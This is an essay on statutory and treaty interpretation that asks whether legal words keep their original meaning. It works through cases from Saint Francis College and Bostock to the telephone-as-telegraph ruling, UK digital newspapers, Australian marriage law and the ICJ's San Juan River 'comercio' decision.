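Looking up what "money" meant in 1937 did not settle this case, because the word's meaning had not changed. Gorsuch wrote that people did not ordinarily use "money" in the wide sense in 1937 and do not now. Both senses existed then, as they do today, so the justices had to choose between them on other grounds. The majority's best evidence was a companion statute on pensions in other industries, in which the same Congress taxed "all remuneration", including benefits paid in any medium other than cash. Congress could have used that wording for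 the railroads but wrote "money" instead. Under the wide sense, the tax would also have covered the food, lodging and train tickets that railroads gave workers in the 1930s, which Congress had meant to leave untaxed.

Breyer replied that Congress may use different words to mean somewhat the same thing. He added that food and train trips are hard to value, while a stock option has a definite price. He also relied on a later amendment exempting one class of stock options, which would have been unnecessary if all options were already exempt. The majority answered that the exemption still had an effect, because it covered the small amounts of cash that companies sometimes pay along with those options. But Gorsuch agreed with Breyer that the Act is not limited to the forms of money common in 1937, so a wire transfer counts if it is a medium of exchange.

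### "Race" in 1866

*Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) is a clearer case of drift. Majid Al-Khazraji, a US citizen born in Iraq, sued a Pennsylvania college that had denied him tenure. He relied on a provision, descended from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. The Supreme Court had already read it as a ban on racial discrimination in contracts. The college argued that Arabs are Caucasian, so any discrimination against him by white colleagues would not have been racial.

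Justice Byron White, writing for a unanimous Court, held that this argument, though reasonable under the popular 1987 classification of three major races, failed because the Act had to be read using the nineteenth-century understanding of race. Dictionaries of that century defined a race as the descendants of a common ancestor, or as a family, tribe, people or nation of the same stock. Encyclopaedias of the time listed Finns, Basques and Arabs among the races, and members of Congress debating the Act had spoken of the Scandinavian, Spanish and Anglo-Saxon races. White concluded that Congress had meant to protect people from discrimination because of their ancestry or ethnic characteristics. Al-Khazraji could proceed with his case, but he would have to prove that the college had acted because he was born an Arab, and not solely because of his religion or country of origin.

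The legislative debates mattered a good deal here because a dictionary shows only that "race" could have the broad sense, while the speeches show lawmakers using it that way as they discussed this bill. That is about as good as evidence of past usage gets. The older sense was also the more generous one, as it was for Oliveira. Reading words in their past sense doesn't always favour employers or the powerful, though it may well have a political slant in some areas of law.

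### Which date counts when lawmakers repeat themselves

Legislatures amend, copy and re-enact statutes, so the words of a law may have several dates. Philosophers distinguish word *types* from *tokens*, which are the separate occurrences of a word. Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose" has three types ("rose", "is", "a") and ten tokens. Solum applies the fixation thesis only to tokens. American states, for example, can enact provisions of the Model Penal Code, a set of draft criminal laws, word for word. "The State" then means Alabama in Alabama's copy and Mississippi in Mississippi's. The wording is one type, and each enactment is a separate token with its own context and date.

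On this view, each use of a phrase in the Constitution is a separate token, so "due process of law" could in principle mean one thing in the amendment of 1791 and another in the amendment of 1868. For most provisions, it makes little difference whether we use the meaning at drafting or at ratification, because the two were only a few years apart. The exception is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which Congress sent to the states in 1789 but which did not gain enough ratifications until 1992. If any of its words had changed meaning in that time, an interpreter would have to choose between the 1789 meaning and the 1992 one.

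When a statute is amended, courts generally read the new words as they were used at the time of the amendment, and the unchanged words as they were used when they were enacted. Re-enactment of a whole text is harder to handle. Suppose the town council of the bridge by-law reissues all its by-laws in 1980 as a single volume, and copies out "No carriage holding poisonous or unseemly goods may stop on the bridge" without discussing it. Read in the English of 1980, the rule would ban railway coaches from a bridge with no rails, so the council far more likely meant to keep the old rule. American courts usually presume that a legislature does not change the law merely by reorganising it into a code. Congress re-enacted the Arbitration Act in 1947 as part of such a reorganisation, and the Court in *New Prime* still asked what the Act's words meant in 1925.

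A re-enacted law can also take on interpretations made since it was first passed. In *Lorillard v. Pons* (1978), Frances Pons sued her employer under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and wanted a jury. The Act did not mention juries in private suits like hers, but it directed courts to enforce it using procedures from the Fair Labor Standards Act, a wage law of 1938. Courts had long allowed juries in private suits under the older law. The Supreme Court presumed that when Congress re-enacts a statute without change, it knows how judges and agencies have read the text and adopts their reading. The Court applied the same presumption to a new statute that borrows parts of an old one, and held that Pons was entitled to a jury.

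Now suppose that a court had ruled in 1950 that a motor van is a "carriage", and that the council re-enacted the by-law in 1980 knowing this. Under the rule in *Lorillard* the by-law covers vans from then on, whatever a speaker of 1880 would have said about the missing horse. The word has become something like a term of art, with its meaning supplied by a judge. This is still compatible with the fixation thesis, because the council of 1980 has made a new communication to readers who know about the ruling. As a description of real legislators, though, the presumption is often generous. Most of them have probably not read the cases. It is more plausible as a guess about the lawyers who draft bills, and about the lawyers who will read them. (A statute that refers to another law which later changes raises a different problem, for which courts have the separate reference canon.)

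### Whether the public had one meaning in mind

We have assumed so far that past readers agreed. Originalists define original public meaning as what a reasonable person, fluent in English and aware of the publicly known facts about a text's drafting, would have understood it to mean when it was adopted. This reader is imaginary, and most originalists decline to count how many actual people held each view. People's expectations about particular cases don't determine the meaning either. As with the solvent on the bridge, a shared mistake about the facts doesn't change what the text means. For example, an order that keeps anyone with a contagious disease out of school doesn't cover psoriasis, even if everyone believes that psoriasis is contagious.

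In *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, Fallon argues that this definition fails in the cases people dispute. Originalists want to read a constitution roughly as we understand remarks in conversation, but in conversation we usually know who is speaking. We learn little from "Let's meet at our usual spot at the usual time" unless we know who said it. The many people who wrote a constitutional provision may have made different assumptions about their readers, and the readers differed too. Drawing on the historian Eric Foner, Fallon explains that ideas of citizenship, liberty and equality were changing when Congress debated the Fourteenth Amendment. Some members said they were unsure what parts of it meant, and others changed their minds during the debates about what rights it should create.

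An originalist can reply that a reasonable person would have weighed the evidence and reached a conclusion. Fallon asks what that evidence would have been evidence of. We know roughly what would make it true that most newspaper readers in 1868 thought the amendment allowed segregated schools. It is much less clear what would make it true that the imaginary reasonable reader thought so, once we know that actual reasonable readers disagreed. Fallon compares original public meaning to gross domestic product, which exists only relative to a theory of how to calculate it. He thinks originalists have not specified their theory well enough to produce an answer.

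He accepts that history rules out some readings. Nobody in 1868 could have taken the Equal Protection Clause to require everyone to eat cornflakes. He also accepts a reading as the meaning where nearly all readers would have agreed on it. His argument therefore does little to undermine *New Prime* or *Saint Francis College*, where most of the evidence pointed one way, but it is a more serious problem for interpreting a phrase like "equal protection of the laws".

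Solum replies that he claims only that the content of a text is fixed. It may be vague, ambiguous or full of gaps and still not change. He grants that there are several kinds of linguistic meaning, such as what the framers intended to convey, what the ratifiers understood, and what the words conveyed apart from any context, but he points out that each belongs to some time in the past. This defends the thesis but allows that it may decide fewer cases. Solum accepts that if the text turned out to be radically indeterminate, one might call the thesis irrelevant. Fallon rejects the suggestion that disputed provisions are simply vague, because he thinks the theory is too loosely specified to produce a single meaning, even a vague one.

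John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, two originalist law professors whose view Solum discusses, argue that the Constitution should be read by the rules that people at the time would have applied to a document of its kind. If lawyers in 1787 had a rule for choosing between two plausible readings, then the text had an answer even if people argued about it in the newspapers. On this account, judges might never need to go beyond interpretation into construction. The proposal supplies some of the specification that Fallon says is missing. But it makes the text's meaning depend partly on legal methods, which ordinary readers may not have expected, and it works only as far as lawyers of the time agreed about the rules. Where they disagreed, Fallon can ask the same question about the rules.

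### Whether later practice adds to the meaning

Some critics object to looking only at the past. Frederick Gedicks, whom Fallon cites, argues that the demands of the present interpreter also shape the meaning of an old text. Others draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that many words have no fixed list of conditions for their use. People extend such a word from case to case, so "freedom of speech" may in time cover things once clearly outside it.

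Solum agrees that words change in this way, and regards it as the reason for asking about dates. The type, which is the phrase as speakers go on using it, changes, but the token that Congress proposed in 1789 remains eighteenth-century English. He also doesn't think it helps to ask what the text means to readers now. If they know that the letter is from the thirteenth century, and what "deer" meant then, they will read it as "animal". To get the modern meaning from them, we would have to ask what the letter would mean if someone had written it today. That would be an imaginary letter, and next year we would have to imagine another one.

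That argument is hard to answer if the question is what the writer communicated. A legal system might still choose to let later usage count. Stephen Sachs, another originalist, observes that if the founders' rules of interpretation had required the law to update with every change in language, the original meaning would matter little. Solum thinks their rules more likely kept the meaning fixed. The historian Saul Cornell suggests that drafters may instead agree on wording without agreeing on what it means, and leave later politicians and judges to settle it. Solum describes such a text as containing an open question rather than a changing meaning.

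## Applying an unchanged meaning to new things

In 1879 an English court had to decide whether a bicycle was a "carriage". Before anyone had built a bicycle, Parliament had made it an offence to drive "any sort of carriage" so furiously as to endanger people on the road. The judges held that the word could cover a bicycle, and that a furious cyclist was the kind of danger Parliament had in mind. A year later another court held that a bicycle was not a "carriage" under a law allowing a toll on a road. Lord Halsbury later explained that the cases differed because the first law was meant to protect the public and deserved the widest scope, while the second was a tax. Lord Leggatt recounts both cases in a separate opinion alongside Hamblen and Burrows's judgment in the UK Supreme Court case *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023).

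Like the motor vans in the bridge example, bicycles can fall under an old word without changing its meaning, provided they meet the condition for applying it. But someone has to state that condition, and the two courts that considered bicycles stated it differently.

### A telephone as a "telegraph"

The Telegraph Act 1869 gave the Postmaster-General, the minister in charge of the mail, a monopoly on sending telegrams. At the time, people sent messages over a wire by breaking and restoring an electric current, which produced clicks in Morse code. Then Bell and Edison invented telephones, which carried the voice. The Edison company argued that the Act could not apply to a process nobody knew about when Parliament passed it.

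The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, testified in the dispute. In *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, he swore that he had written an "exceedingly general" definition of "telegraph" for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without thinking of the telephone. He added that neither Bell's instrument nor Edison's could correctly be called a telegraph. The first statement proves little, because a definition can cover more than its author had in mind. The second is better evidence because it is an expert speaker's judgement about how the word applies.

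The court ruled against the company in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880). Justice Stephen agreed that nobody in Parliament had meant to refer to telephones, but found that Parliament had used "language embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity". The Act's definition of a telegraph covered any equipment that sent messages or other communications "by means of electric signals". Stephen also relied on the purpose of an earlier Act of 1863, which let telegraph companies dig up streets and hang wires over highways. He thought it absurd for those powers to depend on how the companies used the wire to convey information.

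This was a fairly easy case because Parliament had stated the condition in the statutory definition, in general terms. Without that definition, Thomson's evidence about usage would have deserved more weight. The ruling also applied only to the Acts, much as the bumble bee became a "fish" only under California's endangered species law. In 1898 an MP asked whether any court had treated telephones as telegraphs for any purpose other than the monopoly. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister replied by quoting the judgment, which classed telephones as telegraphs "within the meaning of the Acts", and he called its words very wide.

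### What "always speaking" means

British lawyers now discuss such cases under the *always-speaking rule*, the presumption that a statute applies to circumstances as they arise, including ones unknown when Parliament passed it. Hamblen and Burrows say judges should generally take account of later changes in technology, science, social attitudes and the law, even unforeseeable ones, unless a provision's words, context and purpose tie it to a historic meaning. Their practical reason for the rule is that Parliament can't realistically keep updating most statutes.

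The phrase "always speaking" has itself changed meaning. George Coode, a barrister, used it in 1845 to persuade drafters to write laws in the present tense. He argued that because a law is always speaking, "whoever wounds" covers future woundings just as well as "whosoever shall wound".

Leggatt thinks the modern rule is too general to be useful because it lumps together changes that need different treatment. When only the language has changed, he sees no reason to update a statute's meaning. A statute of 1487 called for a jury of "twelve sad men", when "sad" meant sober and discreet, and it would be absurd to read it now as requiring unhappy ones. He regards *R v Munks* (1964) as a mistake of this kind. A husband had wired a French window to give his wife a severe electric shock. The court quashed his conviction for setting an "engine" likely to cause grievous harm, because by then the word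 suggested a machine. When Parliament passed the Act in 1861, the word had meant any product of human ingenuity.

Scientific knowledge is different, and there Leggatt would use the best now available. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that "bodily harm" in the same Act of 1861 could include psychiatric illness, given what doctors had since learned about the link between body and mind. This resembles the solvent on the bridge, though a sceptic might suspect the judges of stretching "bodily" as well. (Leggatt also presumes that words such as "reasonable" call for current standards, but that is because he thinks Parliament expected values to change.)

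He argues that we should presume neither that a law covers a later invention nor that it doesn't. If a council bans vehicles from a park, the question of whether the ban covers skateboards is the same whether skateboards came before or after the ban. This follows from the distinction between sense and extension, and it seems right. For inventions, the always-speaking rule is then only a warning against assuming that a law covers just what its makers had seen.

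### Nurses and Lord Wilberforce's criteria

The Abortion Act 1967 protected people from prosecution "when a pregnancy is terminated by a registered medical practitioner", meaning a doctor. At the time, doctors performed abortions surgically. In a new method that appeared in 1971, a doctor placed a thin tube in the womb, and a nurse could then connect it to a pump and start a flow of prostaglandin, a drug that causes contractions. The treatment could take up to thirty hours, with a doctor on call who might never be needed. The Royal College of Nursing went to court because its members feared they were breaking the law.

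By three votes to two, the House of Lords' *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v. Department of Health* (1981) held that they were not. Later courts, however, have taken their guidance from Lord Wilberforce, who dissented. His criteria were roughly these:

- Judges should begin with the state of affairs that Parliament knew about, and presume that its policy was directed at that.
- They may apply the Act to new facts of the same "genus", or general kind.
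- They may also do so if the Act has a clear purpose that they can fulfil only by extending it.
- They should be less willing to extend an Act designed to be restrictive, and much less willing if the new thing is "different in kind or dimension".
- They may not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had known the facts.

Wilberforce thought that the nurses' large role introduced a new dimension. The Act was a compromise on a bitterly disputed subject, so he wanted to read it cautiously. He also had good linguistic evidence, because Parliament had expressly covered people acting on a doctor's directions in four other Acts, three of them earlier than 1967, but had left such words out of this one.

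Lord Diplock, in the majority, noted that the Act required treatment to take place in a hospital or another approved place, and that hospital treatment is a team effort. He concluded that a doctor "terminates" a pregnancy by choosing the method, personally doing whatever only doctors normally do, giving specific instructions for the rest, and remaining in charge and available throughout. Lord Edmund-Davies, the other dissenter, called the government's similar reading "redrafting with a vengeance".

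The judges disagreed about whether "terminated by" referred to the person who physically did the work or the person responsible for it, but nobody claimed that the phrase had changed its meaning since 1967. English allows both uses. We say that Christopher Wren built St Paul's Cathedral, for example, although he did not lay the stones. When surgeons did the operation themselves, they both did the work and were responsible for it, so earlier practice could not show which of the two Parliament had required.

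The criteria don't show it either, because a judge can't say whether the new method belongs to the same genus without first deciding how broad the genus is.

### Embryos made without fertilisation

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 regulated human embryos outside the body and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then developed cell nuclear replacement, in which they replace an egg's nucleus with one from another cell. The egg can then develop into an embryo without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that such embryos fell outside the Act and that the regulator therefore could not license research on them.

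Quintavalle won at first, when Mr Justice Crane held in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001) that without fertilisation there was no "embryo" as defined. The Court of Appeal reversed him, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The Law Lords read "where fertilisation is complete" as setting when the law begins to protect an embryo, not which embryos it protects. The Act's purpose was to protect live human embryos created outside the body, however they were created. As a House of Commons committee later summarised in *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report*, the regulator had jurisdiction over embryos created with or without fertilisation.

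Lord Bingham saw no conflict between the always-speaking rule and the rule that words keep the meaning they had when Parliament used them. He wrote that an old Act about dogs can't apply to cats, but can apply to animals that people have since come to regard as dogs. He also cited a 1970s case in which a judge held that a tape recording was a "document" under court rules, because one of the main functions of a document is to provide information.

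The reading of "fertilisation" is harder to accept than the general principle. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, a hostile commentary from the British charity Progress Educational Trust, attacks the premise that Parliament did not know embryos could be created without fertilisation. The Warnock Report of 1984, which led to the Act, had discussed cell nuclear replacement. Under the always-speaking rule it doesn't matter whether Parliament could have foreseen a new technique, but Bingham had used Parliament's ignorance to explain why it mentioned fertilisation at all. If members knew of an alternative and still wrote "fertilisation", the word looks more like a deliberate limit, just as Wilberforce thought the omission of words about a doctor's directions was deliberate. The purpose of the Act may still outweigh that, since Parliament is unlikely to have wanted some laboratory embryos to go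 unregulated.

### Digital editions as "newspapers"

British newspapers are zero-rated for value added tax, so readers pay none. From 2010 the publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun* also sold digital editions on tablets, phones and the web, and argued that these were "newspapers" too. The first tribunal found the digital editions essentially the same as the printed ones but ruled against the publisher. A second tribunal reversed that ruling, the Court of Appeal restored it, and in 2023 all five Supreme Court justices agreed with the Court of Appeal.

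Under European law, which still governed the tax in the years at issue, the UK could keep the zero rates it had at the end of 1975 but could not extend them, and judges had to interpret them strictly. Hamblen and Burrows therefore asked what people in 1975 would have considered the defining characteristics of a newspaper. They answered that it was a printed, physical object and that its buyer could read it without owning a device. Digital editions lacked both characteristics, so in this legal setting they differed in kind rather than just in degree. Newspapers with colour photographs or computer typesetting would still qualify, and so probably would those printed on a substitute for paper.

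The publisher argued that Parliament had exempted newspapers to promote literacy, knowledge and informed debate, and that a digital edition serves this purpose as well as a printed one. The judges answered that a rolling online news service serves that purpose too, although nobody had suggested that such a service was a newspaper. They also noted that Parliament expressly extended the zero rate to digital editions in May 2020, which would have been unnecessary if the rate already applied to them.

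They were more confident that print was part of the word's meaning than their evidence justified. They observed that "newspaper" contains the word "paper" and that all newspapers up to then had been printed. But people went on saying "glasses" after opticians switched to plastic lenses, and a feature can be universal without being part of a word's definition. Leggatt thought the word could just as readily take a broader sense. Readers in 2010 naturally said that they read their newspaper on a tablet, and he believed that anyone who had imagined such an edition in 1972 could have called it a new form of newspaper. He ruled against the publisher because a tax exemption requires a strict reading and because Parliament could rationally have treated print and digital editions differently. The law's purpose gave him little guidance, since the tax zero-rates oranges but not orange juice. He wrote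 that the broad reading might well have been right in a statute enacted to promote literacy.

A recent copyright case reached the opposite result on a similar question. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, over an AI model trained partly on Getty's photographs. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the High Court in London held that an "article" under the copyright statute can be intangible. Getty had reminded the judge of the always-speaking rule, according to Keystone Law. The judge reasoned that if "article" covered only physical objects, authors would have no protection when people deal in electronic copies (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty still lost on this claim because the model stored none of its pictures and so was not an "infringing copy". It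 took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). As with the bicycles, the judges read a protective law broadly and a tax exemption narrowly.

### "Marriage" in Australia

Australian judges have often expressed the same idea in Mill's terms. A constitutional word's *connotation*, the attributes a thing must have for the word to apply, stays as it was in 1900, when the British Parliament enacted the Constitution. Its *denotation*, the things that have those attributes, can grow. For example, the Constitution guarantees trial by jury for some crimes. In 1900, juries consisted of men who owned property. The High Court of Australia held in 1993 that the essential attribute of a jury was that it represented the community, so modern juries must be open to women and people without property.

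The difficulty is deciding which attributes are essential. The Constitution lets the federal parliament make laws about "marriage". English lawyers in 1900 usually quoted the definition from *Hyde v Hyde* (1866): the voluntary union for life of one man and one woman, to the exclusion of all others. A same-sex couple can't have a marriage in the constitutional sense if all of that belongs to the connotation, but they can if the connotation is just a lasting union that the law recognises. Justice Michael McHugh remarked in 1999 that the 1901 meaning, at its usual level of abstraction, would deny parliament the power to legislate for same-sex marriage.

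The Australian Capital Territory passed a law allowing same-sex marriage, and the federal government challenged it in the High Court of Australia. In *The Commonwealth v Australian Capital Territory* (2013), the judges held that the whole law was inconsistent with the federal Marriage Act 1961, but that the federal parliament could legislate for same-sex marriage. Hearsay's *The Commonwealth v Australian Capital Territory [2013] HCA 55* (2013) summarises their reading of "marriage" in the Constitution as "a consensual union formed between natural persons in accordance with legally prescribed requirements", which the law treats as lasting and as giving the partners rights and duties.

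That definition mentions neither sex nor the number of people. The judges' best historical argument was that *Hyde* concerned a potentially polygamous marriage in Utah, and that lawyers also used "marriage" for unions under foreign laws that did not fit the English definition. So usage in 1900 was already wider than one man and one woman, but sex could still have been part of the word's meaning. Polygamous marriages were still between men and women, and a definition such as "a legally recognised union of men and women" would fit the same records.

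Both governments and the campaign group that joined the case accepted that the power covered same-sex marriage, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commonwealth v Australian Capital Territory [2013] HCA 55*, so nobody argued for the narrower view. The judges declined to choose between theories of constitutional interpretation and treated marriage as a legal category whose contents legislatures had long been able to change. On that view, the word "marriage" in the Constitution may have worked more like a reference to a changing body of law than like "telegraph".

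### "Because of sex" in *Bostock*

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court decided three cases together. Gerald Bostock lost his job with a Georgia county after he joined a gay softball league. Donald Zarda, a skydiving instructor, lost his after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home dismissed Aimee Stephens after she announced that she would live and work as a woman. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of such individual's" sex. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this ban covers all three dismissals.

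Justice Gorsuch, who also wrote *New Prime*, assumed for argument's sake that "sex" in 1964 meant only the biological distinction between male and female. He then read "because of" in its ordinary legal sense, in which one thing happens because of another if it would not have happened without it. Suppose an employer has two equally good employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men, and dismisses the man for that attraction. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman, so his sex is one of the causes, and the law does not require it to be the only one. The argument about transgender employees has the same form.

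Gorsuch conceded that few people in 1964 would have expected this result, but said their expectations about particular cases were not the law. Courts had already applied Title VII to employers' refusal to hire mothers of young children and to the sexual harassment of men by other men, which few had expected either. He distinguished the case from *New Prime*, where historical evidence showed that a phrase had once had a different meaning. The employers, he said, had offered no such evidence about Title VII.

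Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that comparing a gay man with a woman attracted to men changes both sex and sexual orientation. He argued that an employer who dismisses gay men and lesbians alike is treating the sexes the same. Gorsuch replied that the statute protects individuals, so an employer who dismisses a man for being unmanly and a woman for being unwomanly has broken the law twice. Alito also argued that Americans in 1964 would not have understood discrimination "because of sex" to include dismissing someone for being gay.

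Justice Brett Kavanaugh made the linguistic objection most clearly, in a separate opinion. He argued that people understand a phrase as a whole, and that its ordinary meaning can differ from the combined dictionary meanings of its words. For example, a "cold war" is not a war fought in winter. Speakers in 1964 and in 2020 treated sex discrimination and discrimination over sexual orientation as different things, and legislatures that wanted to ban both named both. He added that the first thirty federal appeals judges to consider the question had all read Title VII as he did.

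The dissents' strongest point here is that *Bostock*, unlike the other cases, concerned a familiar practice. The telephone was new in 1880, and the danger of the solvent was unknown, but employers were already dismissing gay workers in 1964, and everyone knew what that involved. If competent speakers refuse to apply a phrase to a familiar case, that is usually good evidence that the case lies outside the phrase's sense. To keep the 1964 meaning, the majority must say that nearly all readers at the time had missed a consequence of their own words.

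People are bad at following a general rule to conclusions they find unwelcome. An employer in the 1960s who dismissed a white woman for having a black husband might have insisted that he treated both races alike, and many people might have agreed, yet she would have kept her job if she had been black. So the applications people expected are evidence of the sense but not part of it, and they are stronger evidence when the case was familiar and people had no strong motive to misjudge it. In *Bostock* the case was familiar but the prejudice was also strong, so historical evidence of usage alone probably can't settle which explanation is right.

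### How abstractly to state the sense

All these arguments are weakest where they infer the condition for applying a word from its recorded uses. Let *w*₀ be the world when the law was passed and *w*₁ the world now. Past usage shows roughly which things in *w*₀ people applied the word to. But two functions, *f* and *g*, can pick out the same things in *w*₀ and different things in *w*₁, and more examples of the same ordinary kind won't help us choose between them. Lawyers call this the *level-of-generality problem*.

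Suppose first that "newspaper" in 1975 meant printed sheets of news that come out regularly. Suppose next that it meant a regular publication of selected news, whatever the medium. The two versions sort the following things differently:

| Thing | Printed sheets | Regular publication of news |
|---|---|---|
| *The Times* in 1975 | Yes | Yes |
| A colour edition typeset by computer | Yes | Yes |
| The same edition printed on plastic | Yes | Yes |
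| A daily edition downloaded to a tablet | No | Yes |
| A website that updates its stories all day | No | Doubtful, as it has no editions |
| The evening television news | No | Yes |

In the first version, the tablet edition is a new product that replaced some newspapers, and calling it a "newspaper" extends the word. In the second, it was a newspaper from the day it went on sale, although nobody in 1975 had seen a tablet edition. The word need not have changed its meaning in either version.

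The last row shows that the second version is too abstract even for 1975, when television news existed but people did not call it a newspaper. Requiring the news to be in writing fixes this, and the tablet edition still qualifies. The first version has a weakness too. Hamblen and Burrows would probably accept plastic in place of paper, but then they are no longer requiring literal paper and need some other reason to require physical sheets. Their reasons were partly the need for a device and partly the strictness of tax law.

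Better evidence would come from things that had one of the two features but not the other at the time. For example, if volunteers in 1975 recorded the week's local news on tape for blind subscribers, it would help to know whether people called the tape a newspaper without qualification. A statutory definition can also settle how general the meaning is, as it did for the telegraph, and so can wording that lawmakers used elsewhere but avoided here. Without such evidence, the English of 1975 fits both "printed sheets" and "regular written publication", and a court must use other grounds to decide whether to tax the tablet edition.

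## Words whose meaning the authors left open to change

The Australian judges who read "marriage" as a legal category that legislatures could reshape were attributing a choice to the people who wrote the constitution. Authors can decide that a word's meaning should follow something outside the text, such as later law, later knowledge or, more unusually, later usage. A judge who updates the word is then doing what they asked. If the town council had banned "goods that the railway may not carry", a constable would look up the railway rules in force that day, and he would not be rewriting the by-law by doing so.

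Authors rarely say that they have left a word's meaning open to change, so courts have to infer it. International courts have often had to do this, because treaties can last for centuries and changing one usually requires every party's consent.

### Judge Huber's two-part rule

Palmas, also called Miangas, is a small island between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, and the United States claimed Palmas as part of the transfer. The Netherlands said the island was Dutch. Max Huber, a Swiss judge sitting as sole arbitrator, decided the dispute in 1928.

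The American claim rested partly on discovery, since a Spanish explorer had apparently seen the island in October 1526. The law report *Island of Palmas Arbitration Case* (1932) summarises Huber's two-part answer. A tribunal should judge a past event by the law in force when it happened, but whether a right continues to exist depends on how the law has evolved since. So even if sighting an island once gave Spain some kind of title, Spain had to maintain that title by later standards. In the award, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration publishes, Huber noted that since the middle of the eighteenth century international law had increasingly insisted on effective occupation, meaning that a state had to show it had actually governed the place. The Netherlands won because it could show this and Spain could not.

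Lawyers cite the first part for the *principle of contemporaneity*, under which the words of a treaty keep the meaning they had when the parties agreed on them. Huber's second part is about whether a right survives, not what a word means. A driving licence from 1960 still means what it meant then, even if its holder must now pass an eye test to keep it. Lawyers nevertheless sometimes cite the second part for the view that a treaty's words can change in meaning.

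### "Comercio" on the San Juan River

The San Juan River runs along part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. A treaty of 1858 put the border on the Costa Rican bank, so the water is Nicaragua's, but it gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio". The two countries later disagreed about whether this right covered boats carrying tourists. Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states.

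In the International Court of Justice's *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the judges first had to resolve an ordinary ambiguity, whether "objetos" meant physical things or purposes. Nicaragua argued for things, which would have limited the right to boats carrying merchandise. The judges chose purposes, relying only on evidence from the treaty itself or the same period. The next words in the treaty, "whether with Nicaragua", make sense after "purposes of commerce" but not after "articles of commerce". An unratified 1857 treaty between the same countries had used a different phrase for goods, "artículos de comercio". Both countries' English translations, supplied in 1887, used the phrase "for the purposes of commerce".

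They then turned to "comercio". Nicaragua said that in 1858 the word covered only trade in goods. It admitted that carrying passengers on the river was already very profitable, but said nobody called this commerce. Costa Rica cited a secondary definition from nineteenth-century editions of the Spanish academy's dictionary, in which "comercio" could mean any dealings between people. That would have covered villagers visiting each other and officials bringing them health care. The judges rejected this reading because it would cover nearly every trip on the river, so the phrase would limit nothing.

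They rejected Nicaragua's reading too, but not because of what people said in 1858. They agreed that a court must look for what the parties jointly intended when they made the treaty. In their view, though, the parties may have intended a word to have a content that could evolve, and a court should normally presume this when two conditions hold:

- The term is generic, so the parties must have known that its meaning was likely to change.
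- The treaty is to last for a very long time, or is "of continuing duration".

Because "comercio" names a whole class of activity and the treaty has no end date, the judges concluded that the word has whatever meaning it bears "on each occasion on which the Treaty is to be applied". Boats carrying passengers for a real price, including tour boats, therefore qualify, but police boats do not. The judges did not decide whether the word's meaning had changed, only that the present meaning would govern if it had. *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (Opinio Juris, 2009) quotes the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's summary that the 2009 meaning governs rather than the 1858 meaning.

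The judges took their presumption from *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), a case between Greece and Turkey. When Greece joined a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, it excluded disputes about its "territorial status". The court held that the meaning of this phrase followed the evolution of international law, so it covered rights over the seabed that the law had not yet recognised when Greece joined. In 2009 the judges called this reasoning "fully transposable" to the words of a treaty. It transfers easily to other legal concepts, but less easily to "commerce", a word that merchants and boatmen use. Someone who agrees to be bound by later law at least knows who will make it, while the ordinary meaning of "commerce" can shift without any lawmaker deciding anything.

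### Two judges who reached the same result differently

Judge Leonid Skotnikov (2009), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, agreed that Costa Rica could carry tourists but called the reasoning a "mechanical application" of *Aegean Sea*. He saw no evidence that either country had wanted the meaning of "comercio" to evolve. He thought Nicaragua, which was giving up part of its control over its own river, was unlikely to have agreed to give up more as Spanish changed. He also thought "comercio" had meant trade in goods, because that was the main definition in the academy's 1852 dictionary and an 1868 commercial treaty between the two countries dealt only with goods.

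Skotnikov decided for Costa Rica because of how the two countries had acted after the treaty was made. Costa Rican tour boats had used the river for at least ten years, and Nicaragua had regulated them without protest, although it repeatedly objected to police boats. In 1994 the two countries' tourism ministers had signed an agreement about tourism on the river. He concluded from this that the countries had come to agree on what the treaty allowed. The majority also accepted that later practice can change a treaty by tacit agreement, but it did not rely on that in this case.

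Gilbert Guillaume, whom Nicaragua had appointed as a judge for this case only, also doubted the presumption in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* (2009). He quoted an earlier judge's point that states signing a treaty are influenced by the law they know, not by law that doesn't exist yet. But he thought the word had probably covered passengers from the start. In the mid-nineteenth century, boatmen on the San Juan charged to carry emigrants from the American east coast, who were travelling to California and wanted to avoid sailing around South America. If carrying those emigrants was commerce, then so is carrying tourists, who are a newer kind of paying passenger.

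Guillaume's evidence shows that people paid for the journey, which Nicaragua had admitted, but not that they called the business "comercio". Skotnikov's dictionary is more relevant, but its main definition, about buying and selling "things", may describe the word's typical use rather than its limits. Neither judge cited a document from the 1850s that used the word in a way that clearly included or excluded a passenger service, which is the kind of evidence that would distinguish the two readings.

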